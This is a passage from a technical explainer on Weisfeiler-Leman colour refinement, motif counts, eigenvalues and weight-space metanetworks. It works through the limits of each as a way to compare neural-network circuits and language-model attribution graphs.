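Many popular designs take the average or the maximum over neighbours instead, and these are weaker than colour refinement. The average of two identical vectors is the same as the average of three, so a network that averages can't separate a ring, in which every node has two neighbours, from a graph in which every node has three. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on two collections of unlabelled graphs from Reddit. The networks that averaged got 50.0% right with two classes and 20.0% with five, the same as guessing, while GIN got 92.4% and 57.5%. When the researchers supplied each node's number of neighbours as a feature, an averaging network improved to 71.2% and 41.3%. The choice between sum and average mattered much less on the other seven collections, where nodes carried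 either chemical labels or their number of neighbours.

### What the test counts

A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A *homomorphism* places a small pattern on a graph so that every edge of the pattern lands on an edge of the graph, though different nodes of the pattern may land on the same node. Dell, Grohe and Rattan, in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (2018), and Dvořák independently showed that colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both.

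A tree with $m$ edges has $6 \times 2^m$ homomorphisms into both the ring and the two triangles. The first node of the tree can go on any of six nodes, and each later node must go next to one already placed, which leaves two choices. The same calculation gives $n \times d^m$ for any graph with $n$ nodes that each have $d$ neighbours, so colour refinement cannot distinguish two such graphs with the same $n$ and $d$. Counting homomorphisms from a triangle does distinguish the ring from the two triangles, because there are 0 into the ring and 12 into the two triangles, six into each.

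Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* that the patterns message-passing networks can count by homomorphism are exactly the forests (collections of separate trees). For every pattern with a cycle, including triangles, squares and all longer cycles, there are two graphs with different homomorphism counts that the networks cannot distinguish.

Colour refinement also fails to count some patterns that contain no cycle. A homomorphism may map two nodes of a pattern to the same node, but a researcher who counts motifs usually wants copies whose nodes are all distinct. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* explains that the number of these copies depends on the homomorphism counts of every graph that can be made by merging nodes of the pattern. A path of four nodes becomes a triangle when its two ends merge, so colour refinement can't determine the number of four-node paths.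 For example, the ring has six of them and the two triangles have none.

Circuits often contain cycles if edge directions are ignored. For example, when an attention head affects a later head both directly through the residual stream and indirectly through an MLP layer between them, the three components form a triangle. A kernel based on colour refinement can detect that each of the three has two connections, but it can't in general determine that they connect to each other.

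### Random graphs and named nodes

Pairs like the ring and the triangles are rare among random graphs. Shervashidze and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Babai and Kučera that colour refinement is a valid isomorphism test for almost all graphs. The survey *Graph Kernels* (2020) describes it as working in most practical cases. In a large random graph, nodes differ in how many neighbours they have, and their neighbours differ as well, so most nodes have a unique colour after a few rounds.

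This does not apply directly to neural networks, because their graphs are not random. In a plain layered network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Without the weights and biases, all the neurons in a hidden layer look alike. Two networks with the same layer sizes then have isomorphic graphs whatever they compute, so only labels such as the weights and biases could distinguish them.

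The best possible labels are unique names that mean the same thing in both graphs. If the ring's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order and the triangles are 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, node 1 has neighbours 2 and 6 in the ring but 2 and 3 in the triangles, so its colour differs after one round. With such names, one round distinguishes any two graphs that differ, because listing every node's neighbours by name lists all the edges. If the edges have labels too, the lists have to include them. One round then also distinguishes the toy network from the version with its two output weights exchanged, which no method could do from the sorted list of weights.

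Naming nodes can cause errors if nobody knows which node corresponds to which. Attribution graphs of the same model, drawn with the same transcoder, have a natural set of names because each feature is the same unit in every graph. Neurons in two separately trained models have no such names, since neuron 17 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. Naming them by position would separate two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Arbitrary names therefore lead to separating by mistake, whereas leaving nodes unnamed leads to merging by mistake.

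Partial labels are a compromise. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the test in which each node's starting colour records whether it belongs to a copy of a chosen small pattern. If the pattern is a triangle, all the nodes of the ring start with the colour "not in a triangle" and all the others start with "in a triangle". The graphs then share no colours in any round, so their normalised kernel score falls from 1 to 0. Isomorphic graphs still get the same colours, because the labels depend only on the wiring. But the researcher has to guess in advance which pattern will matter.

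### Motif counts and eigenvalues

Counting small patterns directly is an older alternative. A *motif count* (or graphlet count) lists how often each possible arrangement of three, four or five nodes occurs in a graph. Any six-node graph has 20 sets of three nodes, and these divide up as follows:

| Connections among the three nodes | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all three edges | 0 | 2 |
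| two edges | 6 | 0 |
| one edge | 12 | 18 |
| no edges | 2 | 0 |

Three-node motif counts separate this pair easily, but they fail to separate some graphs that colour refinement can. For example, one tree has a node with three branches of lengths 1, 1 and 3, and another has a node with three branches of lengths 1, 2 and 2. Each tree has six nodes, of which one has three neighbours, two have two and three have one. Neither tree contains a triangle, so the three-node counts depend only on these numbers. Both trees have 5 sets of three nodes with two edges, 10 with one edge and 5 with none. Colour refinement separates the trees in its second round, because the branching node is next to two end nodes in the first tree and only one in the second.

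Larger motifs would distinguish more graphs but take longer to count. Shervashidze and colleagues also note that the efficient counting methods available to them worked only for unlabelled graphs, which is a drawback when labels identify the feature each node represents.

*Spectral* summaries use the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, a table $A$ with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined and a 0 elsewhere. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which $Ax = \lambda x$ has a nonzero solution $x$. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the eigenvalues, so they are a valid summary of the graph.

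The ring has the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2, and the two triangles have 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1. These must differ because the sum of the cubes of a graph's eigenvalues equals the number of three-step walks that return to their start, and each triangle contributes six such walks. The sum is 0 for the ring and 12 for the two triangles.

But eigenvalues cannot distinguish a star of five nodes from a four-node ring plus an isolated node, because both graphs have the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0, −2. Colour refinement separates them in one round, since the centre of the star has four neighbours and no node in the other graph has more than two.

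| Pair of graphs | Colour refinement | Three-node motif counts | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-node ring and two triangles | equal | different | different |
| Five-node star, and four-node ring plus isolated node | different | different | equal |
| Tree with branches 1, 1, 3 and tree with branches 1, 2, 2 | different | equal | different |

Each summary fails on a pair that the other two separate, so it makes sense to combine them, but even all three together cannot separate some pairs. One such pair is the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which can both be drawn on the sixteen squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard. The rook's graph joins two squares if a rook can move between them. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps around at its edges, and each square is joined to the squares on its left and right, above and below, and to the two next to it along one diagonal direction.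 In both graphs every node has six neighbours, any two nodes share exactly two neighbours, and all three summaries are equal. However, every node's six neighbours form two triangles in the rook's graph and a six-node ring in the Shrikhande graph.

### Higher-order tests

The obvious way to make colour refinement stronger is to colour groups of nodes instead of single nodes. The version for pairs starts by giving each ordered pair $(u, v)$ one of three colours, depending on whether the two are the same node, joined, or not joined. In each round it then goes through every possible third node $w$:

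$$c_t(u,v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_{t-1}(u,v),\ \{\!\!\{\, \big(c_{t-1}(w,v),\ c_{t-1}(u,w)\big) : w \in V \,\}\!\!\}\Big)$$

In a triangle, any two joined nodes have one common neighbor $w$. Joined nodes in the six-node ring have none, so the test separates the ring from the triangles in its first round.

Researchers number these tests in two ways. In the older convention, often called "folklore", the pair version is 2-WL. Morris and colleagues use a slightly different update, which examines the replacements for each position in a group separately, and their $k$-WL is only as powerful as the folklore test of order $k-1$. In papers that follow their numbering, "3-WL power" means the power of the pair version above.

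*Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) gives the general form of the result about trees. Under the folklore numbering, $k$-WL fails to separate two graphs exactly when they have equal homomorphism counts for every pattern of treewidth at most $k$. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a cycle, and $k$ for $k+1$ nodes that are all joined to each other. The pair version ($k=2$) therefore covers cycles of every length, but it can miss groups of four nodes that are all joined, which have treewidth 3. For example, it cannot separate the rook's graph, which has eight such groups (the rows and columns of the board), from the Shrikhande graph, which has none. The version for triples separates them.

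A graph with $n$ nodes has $n^k$ ordered groups of $k$, so the computation and memory required rise steeply with $k$. A pruned attribution graph with 500 nodes has 250,000 pairs, 125 million triples and 62.5 billion groups of four. Pairs are manageable at that size, but triples are already difficult. Morris and colleagues used unordered groups in their higher-order networks to save memory. In *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019) found a more efficient way to match the power of the pair version. Their network stores one vector per pair of nodes and multiplies the resulting matrices. Squaring an adjacency matrix counts the neighbours that two nodes share, which is the information needed to tell the ring from the triangles.

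Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that for every $k$ there are non-isomorphic graphs that $k$-WL can't separate. A simple version of their idea produces the ring and the triangles. It starts with two copies of every node of a triangle. Joining the copies in parallel for each edge of the triangle, first to first and second to second, gives two triangles. Crossing the two connections along one of the edges gives a six-node ring instead.

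The actual construction does this with larger and more densely connected graphs, and replaces each node with a small gadget. The gadgets allow the crossing to be moved from one edge to another by renaming nodes, but no renaming can remove it. When the original graph is well enough connected for the chosen $k$, any $k$ nodes that the test examines together are consistent with the crossing being somewhere else, so the test assigns the same colours to the crossed and uncrossed graphs. Such graphs are very artificial, and it's hard to see why ordinary training would produce one, but they show that no fixed order of the test can distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

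### Does more power mean better accuracy?

Much of the research on graph networks since 2018 has aimed to build networks that can distinguish graphs colour refinement cannot. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the networks more accurate on real data.

Some experiments suggest that the test's limits matter in practice. Morris and colleagues reported that their higher-order networks reduced the average error by 54.45% across twelve prediction tasks on molecules, but the gains in classifying graphs were slight. Xu and colleagues had mixed results. Their network classified 92.4% of the two-class Reddit collection correctly, compared with 81.0% for the WL kernel. On a collection of 4,110 chemical compounds, the kernel did better, with 86.0% to the network's 82.7%. Xu and colleagues proved that their network can't separate any graphs that colour refinement confuses, so its advantage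 on Reddit can't come from greater power to distinguish graphs. It probably comes from learning which subtrees are similar or relevant to the task, which the kernel can't do.

Franks and colleagues mathematically constructed collections of graphs in which colour refinement separates every pair after one round, yet the WL kernel does no better than random guessing on graphs outside the training set. The test distinguishes two graphs by giving them different summaries, but a classifier also needs the summaries of graphs in the same class to fall on the same side of some boundary, which the test does not ensure.

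Message-passing networks that could distinguish more graphs often did better on new data, although learning theory seemed to predict the opposite. Earlier work had linked the number of graphs that 1-WL distinguishes to the *VC dimension* of these networks. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way, and a higher one usually means a greater risk of fitting accidents in the training data.

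Franks and colleagues explain this by the *margin* $\lambda$, half the gap between the two classes of summaries. For summaries inside a ball of radius $r$, they show that the relevant VC dimension grows in proportion to $r^2/\lambda^2$. Extra power helps if it widens the gap relative to the spread of the data. For example, adding triangle labels to the ring and the two triangles increases the distance between their normalised summaries from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible. If the classes were unrelated to triangles, the same labels could just add noise.

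Zhang and colleagues object instead that the WL hierarchy is too coarse. A designer can prove a network "strictly more powerful than 1-WL" by showing one toy pair of graphs that it separates, which reveals little about what else the network can do. They propose listing the patterns that each type of network can count by homomorphism, and report that this measure agrees well with performance on a range of tasks. *Fine-Grained Expressive Power of Weisfeiler-Leman* (Zhou and Zhang, 2024) extended the approach with a program that works out which patterns each test in a large family can count.

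These positions can be reconciled. Counting a pattern is useful when the answer depends on that pattern, but a general ranking of tests by power does not show whether the answer does. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 graph network designs in one scheme and still describes choosing the best design for a given dataset as an empirical problem.

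For comparing neural mechanisms, the theory is most reliable when it shows that a method cannot distinguish two circuits. If the Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) test cannot tell the circuits apart under the chosen labels, neither can any WL kernel based on colour counts or any standard message-passing network, and the researcher needs better labels or a different summary. If the test can tell them apart and they have the same number of nodes, the normalised kernel score will be below 1 once it includes enough rounds. However, only measurements on real circuits can show whether the score falls further for a change in mechanism than for a harmless variation.

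## When equal graph summaries allow different behaviour

If colour refinement fails to separate two circuits, the failure may be harmless, because the circuits may do the same thing. Identical colours guarantee identical outputs when the labels include input names and exact edge weights, but circuits with identical colours can behave differently when the inputs are unnamed.

### Two circuits with the same colours

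The six-node ring and the two triangles from the previous section can serve as wiring plans for small circuits. Each circuit has six inputs, which are on (1) or off (0). For every edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ of the plan, the circuit has one hidden unit, and a single output unit adds up the hidden units and subtracts 2:

$$h_{ij} = \max(0,\ x_i + x_j - 1), \qquad y = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{ij} h_{ij} - 2\Big)$$

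A hidden unit is 1 when both its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore positive (the circuit "fires") when at least three edges of the plan have both ends on. Circuit A uses the ring 1-2-3-4-5-6-1, and circuit B uses the triangles 1-2-3 and 4-5-6.

When exactly three inputs are on, A never fires, because any three nodes of the ring have at most two edges among them. B fires when the three inputs form one of its triangles, as they do in 2 of the 20 possible patterns.

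When four inputs are on, two are off. Each input belongs to two of the six edges, so switching off two inputs that share an edge disables three edges and leaves three, just enough for the circuit to fire. Switching off two that don't share an edge leaves only two edges, which is too few. Each plan has six pairs of inputs that share an edge, so both circuits fire for 6 of the 15 patterns with four inputs on.

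| Inputs on | Patterns | A fires for | B fires for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Renumbering the inputs can't make the circuits agree, since it doesn't change how many patterns make each one fire.

The circuits themselves, with 13 nodes each, are WL-indistinguishable if the starting colours record only whether a node is an input, a hidden unit with bias −1 or the output unit with bias −2. All the weights are 1. In both circuits, every input feeds two hidden units, every hidden unit has two inputs and feeds the output, and the output receives six hidden units, so colour refinement never splits a colour. The circuits' normalised WL kernel score is therefore exactly 1, and every standard message-passing network gives them the same vector. A classifier trained on any number of such graphs to predict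 whether a circuit can fire with three inputs on must give A and B the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

Three-node motif counts distinguished the ring from the triangles, but they don't distinguish the two circuits. Each triangle of the plan has become a six-node loop of alternating inputs and hidden units, and neither circuit contains a triangle. Eigenvalues still distinguish the circuits. The largest is $\sqrt{10}$ for both, but the next is $\sqrt{3}$ for A and 2 for B.

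If the inputs are named, one round is enough to tell A and B apart, because the colour of a hidden unit then includes the names of its two inputs. A has units for the pairs 3-4 and 6-1, where B has units for 1-3 and 4-6. Such names are usually available, because an input to a real network has a fixed meaning, such as the brightness of a particular pixel. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) describes the usual practice for plain layered networks, which is to give each input and output node its own mark and to give hidden neurons in the same layer a shared mark, since their order means nothing.

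### Equal colours with named inputs

Names on the inputs do more than rescue this one example. Let the colour of a node depend only on what feeds into it, so that colours flow in the same direction as the computation:

$$c(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(\ell(v),\ \{\!\!\{\, \big(w_{uv},\, c(u)\big) : u \to v \,\}\!\!\}\Big)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the exact weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$. The label $\ell(v)$ is the name of the input if $v$ is an input, and otherwise the operation $\sigma_v$ and the bias $b_v$ of the node. On an input $x$, the activation of a node that is not an input is

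$$a_v(x) = \sigma_v\Big(b_v + \sum_{u \to v} w_{uv}\, a_u(x)\Big)$$

The claim is that if node $v$ of one network and node $v'$ of another have the same colour, then $a_v(x) = a_{v'}(x)$ for every $x$.

The proof goes layer by layer. Two input nodes with the same colour have the same name, so they hold the same value. Now take two later nodes with the same colour, and suppose the claim holds for all earlier layers. HASH never gives two different descriptions the same colour, so the nodes have the same operation, the same bias and the same collection of incoming (weight, colour) pairs. We can therefore match their incoming edges one to one, so that matched edges have equal weights and start from nodes of the same colour. Those starting nodes have equal activations by assumption, so the two sums are equal, and applying the same operation to them gives equal results.

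If the output nodes of two networks have the same colour, the networks compute the same function, even on inputs that nobody has tested. The four tests of the toy network missed the silent third neuron, but this neuron gives the output node a third incoming edge, which changes the node's colour.

Every label in the proof is necessary. Circuits A and B show why names are needed. Without weights, the toy network has the same colours as the version with its output weights swapped. Without biases, the silent neuron $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ would have the same colour as $h_1$. The number of rounds also matters, because a network with 20 layers needs 20 rounds before a change to its first layer is certain to show up at the output.

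Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved a closely related result in *D-VAE*. Their system turns network architectures into vectors so that a search program can look for better architectures. It processes each node after all the nodes that feed into it. They showed that every computation gets a unique vector as long as the aggregation and update steps both give different outputs for different inputs. Their graphs record each layer's type but no trained weights, so two networks with the same vector can compute different functions if they were trained differently. The paper also notes that treating a node's inputs as an unordered collection is enough for addition but not for operations such as subtraction, where the edges need labels showing which input comes first.

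Separately trained networks share almost no exact colours, so the theorem rarely applies to them. The vectors of a message-passing network are more useful for comparing such networks, because two vectors can be close without being equal.

### Reading a function from its weights

A *metanetwork* is a network that takes another network's weights as input. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) proves that its metanetwork design can approximate the input network's forward pass, computing that network's output on a chosen input from the weights alone. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for message passing on the computation graph of any feedforward network. Each round of message passing can carry out one layer of the computation, much as in the proof above.

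Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, built a general theory on these results for plain layered networks. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns properties of a network that depend only on the function it computes. Write $f_v$ for the function computed with weights $v$, $\Psi$ for the property and $K$ for a closed and bounded set of possible weights. If $\Psi$ is continuous, meaning that small changes to the function change it only slightly, then for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a metanetwork $\Phi$ with

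$$\sup_{v \in K} \big\lVert \Psi(f_v) - \Phi(v) \big\rVert < \varepsilon$$

The proof has two steps. First, if two sets of weights compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, and a metanetwork that simulates the forward pass on that input separates them. Second, by a general approximation theorem, a family of metanetworks of this kind can approximate any continuous target that has the same value for any two sets of weights that no metanetwork in the family separates. A property of the function meets this condition because, by the first step, such weights compute the same function.

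Dayan and colleagues made the argument for Navon and colleagues' design, then proved that four other designs, including message passing on the weight graph, have exactly the same power. All five designs treat inputs and outputs as fixed and ignore only the order of hidden neurons, so circuits A and B are not a counterexample.

The largest output a network gives on a bounded range of inputs is one such continuous property, and it would expose the silent neuron. A yes-or-no property, such as whether the output ever exceeds 100, is not continuous, because a tiny change to the function can flip the answer. A metanetwork that estimates the largest output still answers this question correctly unless that output is close to 100. In principle, message passing on the full weight graph can therefore reveal a planted behaviour that no test has triggered.

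### Same function, different wiring

The guarantee covers the function but not everything about the weights. Some useful quantities depend on more than the function, such as the sum of the squared weights or how sharply the training loss curves around them. Proposition 6.2 in the paper by Dayan and colleagues shows that metanetworks of this kind miss some of these. The proof uses two networks with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. All biases are zero, and all weights outside the middle layer are 1. Each neuron in the second hidden layer takes its input from two neurons in the first:

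| Neuron in the second hidden layer | Its sources in the first network | Its sources in the second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 4 |

The middle weights form the matrix $W$ in the first network and $W'$ in the second. Each row corresponds to one line of the table, with a 1 for each source in that line and a 0 everywhere else.

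Drawn as graphs, the connections between the two hidden layers form one ring of eight nodes in the first network and two rings of four in the second. Colour refinement can't separate them, for the same reason it can't separate the six-node ring from the triangles. But $W$ has rank 3 and $W'$ has rank 2. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Reordering neurons doesn't change the rank, so the two networks differ by more than the order of their neurons.

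Both networks compute $8\max(0, x)$. All four neurons in the first hidden layer have the activation $\max(0, x)$, so it makes no difference which two of them feed a given neuron in the second layer. The proof by layers shows that whenever inputs have names, nodes with the same colour carry the same signal, so swapping one for another as the source of an edge leaves the output unchanged.

The first-layer weight matrices of A and B also differ in rank, with 5 for A and 6 for B. In the ring, adding 1 to every odd-numbered input and subtracting 1 from every even-numbered one leaves all six sums $x_i + x_j$ unchanged, so the sums don't determine the inputs. In a triangle, the three sums determine the three inputs. The difference in wiring affects behaviour here because the six inputs can take different values.

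Combining the two examples shows that equal colours guarantee the same function but not the same response to activation patching, and that response is the basis for judging whether two networks use the same algorithm. If the six inputs of A and B are replaced with six identical units that each copy a single on/off input $x$, both circuits output 0 when $x$ is off and 4 when it is on. They now compute the same function, and they remain WL-indistinguishable even with $x$ named. If a researcher then runs them with $x$ on and patches three of the copies with their values from the run with $x$ off, the other three stay on. Circuit B fires for 2 of the 20 ways of choosing which three to patch, and A fires for none.

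One can place these metanetworks between two of the standards of sameness introduced earlier. Dayan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{same weights up to order} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same to every metanetwork} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same function}$$

and that neither arrow can be reversed. The matrices $W$ and $W'$ break the first arrow in reverse.

One design can distinguish these two networks because it uses attention to compare the rows of a weight matrix with each other, and only $W'$ has duplicate rows. Dayan and colleagues construct a version that outputs 8/33 for the first network and 16/33 for the second.

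### General position

The problem with $W$ and $W'$ arises because some neurons look alike. Dayan and colleagues exclude this case with a condition called *general position*, which requires all the biases within each hidden layer to differ. They prove in Theorem 6.3 that, under this condition, the metanetworks can approximate every continuous property of the weights that does not depend on neuron order, including properties that distinguish wiring like $W$ from wiring like $W'$.

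The biases act as names. A metanetwork can compute the rank of each neuron's bias within its layer (here "rank" just means position in a sorted list), by counting how many biases are smaller:

$$\mathrm{rank}(i) = \big|\{\, j : b_j < b_i \,\}\big|$$

Sorting the neurons this way puts every reordered copy of a network into the same standard order. The metanetwork can then treat the weights as one long list and process them with an ordinary network, which can approximate any continuous function of that list. For example, if the six hidden biases of circuits A and B differed slightly from one another, each hidden unit would have its own colour, and the colour of each input would show which two units it feeds. The circuits would then be distinguishable even with unnamed inputs.

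Weights that violate the condition are infinitely rare among all real-valued weights, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Dayan and colleagues tested the condition on 60,000 small pretrained networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network represents an image of one handwritten digit by computing the brightness at any given position. They rounded the biases in each layer to $2^q$ evenly spaced levels, as in *quantisation*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

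| Precision of the biases | Networks in general position |
| --- | --- |
| full | 100% |
| 16 bits | 97.98% |
| 12 bits | 72.66% |
| 8 bits | 0.62% |

At 8 bits, the networks still drew recognisable digits. Most of the decline would be expected by chance. Two layers of 32 neurons contain 992 same-layer pairs whose biases could coincide, so if the biases were spread evenly over the levels, a fraction of about $e^{-992/2^q}$ of the networks would have no coincidence at $q$ bits. This fraction is 98% at 16 bits, 78% at 12 bits and 2% at 8 bits.

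The 16-bit result is much less reassuring for wide networks. A layer of 4,096 neurons, a modest width for a language model, has 8.4 million pairs of neurons. By the same arithmetic, about 128 of those pairs would share a bias with 65,536 levels, so the condition would almost always fail.

Neurons can also be told apart by their incoming weights instead of their biases. Dayan and colleagues prove the same theorem for networks in which no two neurons in a layer have incoming weights of the same total size, for several ways of measuring size. When they accepted networks that met at least one of six such conditions, the share that qualified at 8 bits rose from 0.62% to about 80%. At 6 bits and below, a substantial fraction still failed all six.

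A network can also fail these conditions without being confused with another network. Two neurons with equal biases still get different colours if their incoming weights differ and the test can tell apart the neurons that feed them. Once every neuron has its own colour, equal colour counts imply isomorphic weight graphs. The percentages measure how often a convenient sufficient condition holds, and actual confusion is probably much rarer than failure of that condition. Confusion would be most likely in extremely coarse networks, such as those whose weights are all 0 or 1.

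For transformers, the results hold only in part. Dayan and colleagues show that message passing on a transformer's weights can approximate any continuous property that ignores neuron order, but only when the weights are in general position. In MLP layers, the biases must again differ. In attention layers, the rows of two of the weight matrices must differ in total size. Some language models have no biases in their MLP layers, so for these the result would have to rely on the conditions on weight size.

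They do not extend Theorem 6.1, which needs no such condition, to transformers. One obstacle is that an attention layer uses the same weights at every position in the text. Lim and colleagues proved their forward-pass result for computation graphs. These repeat a shared weight wherever the network uses it, so they grow with input length. Lim and colleagues expected a similar result for their more compact graph, which has one edge per weight, but left the proof to future work.

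### Different colours for the same function

The converse of the second arrow also fails, because two networks can compute the same function and still have different colours. For example, doubling $h_1$ in the toy network and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, but the bias of $h_1$ changes from −1 to −2, so its colour differs before the first round.

This works for any neuron that uses the ReLU function, $\max(0, \cdot)$, because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Since every hidden neuron can have its own $\alpha$, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same function, even when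 neuron order is ignored.

Dayan and colleagues use a two-neuron network to show that this change affects the outputs of metanetworks. One metanetwork adds up the first-layer weights, so its output is 1 for the original network and $\alpha$ for the rescaled one.

Rescaling can distort a similarity score badly. Take circuit A and set $\alpha = 4$ for all six hidden units, so that each has incoming weights of 4, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of ¼. With named inputs, exact weights and colours that flow forward, the normalised WL kernel over two rounds gives these scores:

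| Compared with circuit A | Input patterns on which the output differs | WL kernel score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit B | 6 of 64 | 0.93 |
| Circuit A, rescaled | 0 of 64 | 0.28 |

The circuit that behaves differently from A gets the higher similarity score, because most of its labels match A's and the behavioural difference comes from two hidden units. The rescaled circuit behaves the same as A, but none of its hidden units match A's under the kernel. Any threshold low enough to accept the rescaled circuit therefore also accepts the one that behaves differently.

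A researcher can remove the effect by rescaling each neuron to a standard scale before the comparison. For $h_1$ in the toy network, the incoming weights and bias (1, 1, −1) have length $\sqrt{3}$. Dividing them by $\sqrt{3}$ and multiplying the outgoing weight of 2 by $\sqrt{3}$ gives an outgoing weight of $2\sqrt{3}$. The doubled version, with (2, 2, −2) and an outgoing weight of 1, normalises to the same numbers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues build this kind of normalisation into message passing. They also treat networks with tanh or sine activations, where the only allowed factors are 1 and −1.

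Under certain mathematical conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function of a fixed layered network. In practice, other changes can also preserve it, such as adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, or splitting a neuron into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. In attention layers, each score depends on the dot product of the query $W_Q x$ and the key $W_K x'$, so in the basic design one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}$ without changing any score. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example from arithmetic, where $x + 1 - 1$ and $x$ are different computations of the same function. Recognising all such cases would require understanding what the operations do, which is much harder than matching labels.

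### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 6.1 shows that a suitable metanetwork exists but doesn't limit its size. For some properties, such as a network's largest output, the metanetwork probably has to be enormous. Hidden units like those in A and B compute "and", and similar units can compute "or" and "not", so a ReLU network can encode any logical formula. Determining whether any input makes that network's output fire is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A metanetwork that accurately estimated the largest output of every such network would solve the satisfiability problem.

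Even reading the weights takes a lot of computation. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that, with one exception, earlier methods that respect neuron order had not gone beyond networks with tens of thousands of parameters. The exception handled a language model with about 111 million parameters, but it had to sample 5% of the edges and took more than ten seconds per prediction. A method that samples edges can't guarantee that it will detect a difference between two networks, because the difference may be in a weight that the sample leaves out. The new method does some message passing between neurons and then merges each layer, attention head or block into a single node. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* tests it on models of up to 86 million parameters, still far smaller than most language models in use.

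Once a researcher rounds the weights, equal colours no longer imply equal functions. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs with activations of up to 1, and rounding hides differences of up to 0.001 in each weight, the sums in two neurons of the same colour can differ by as much as 4.1. Later layers may enlarge the error. A metanetwork can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose two networks have 40 on/off inputs and their outputs differ by 1 on a single input pattern. Their average outputs over all patterns then differ by about $10^{-12}$, so a metanetwork that estimates the average has to be more accurate than that to distinguish the networks.

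The theorems also don't show that training will find a good metanetwork. Dayan and colleagues leave that to future work, along with how well a trained metanetwork does on new networks. The evidence so far is mixed. In a common test, each network draws one picture, and the metanetwork has to work out from the network's weights what the picture shows. In 2024, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues got 96.6% right for handwritten digits and 80.8% for items of clothing, but only 38.8% for small colour photographs from ten classes. A message-passing design covered by Theorem 6.1 got 36.0% on the photographs. What a network draws depends only on its function, so the theorem suggests that the difficulty is in the training, the data or the size of the metanetwork. Data clearly matter, since accuracy rose from 38.8% to 57.0% with 20 networks per photograph, each trained from a different random start.

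Building the right symmetries into a metanetwork helps more than training it on examples of them. On the clothing pictures, the message-passing design scored 68.0% on its own and 72.0% when its training data included rescaled copies. The version with built-in normalisation scored over 80%.

Trained metanetworks also disagree with one another. In *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks*, Yeom and Lee (2025) trained several on the same task from different random starts. On the colour photographs, one metanetwork was right and another wrong on 22.9% of the test examples. The figure was 6.2% for ordinary image classifiers that the researchers stopped training at the same accuracy. The metanetworks' internal vectors were also less alike than the classifiers', and did not become more alike during training. The study covered only one kind of task, but a learned graph comparison would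 use those vectors. Anyone who compares mechanisms this way would do well to train several metanetworks and check that they agree about which pairs are similar.

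## What is lost when the graph is drawn

The theorems about metanetworks apply to a full weight graph with exact weights. Researchers who study language models usually compare attribution graphs or circuits instead, and drawing one of these discards information. If two mechanisms produce the same graph, no method that uses only the graph can tell them apart.

### Frozen attention and error nodes

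Because attribution graphs keep attention patterns fixed, they don't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first, because that happens in the attention scores.

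The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer B to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Separate experiments found three features that seem to mark correct answers and strongly affect the result. A model that chose B for a bad reason, such as a tendency to pick the second option, could produce much the same graph.

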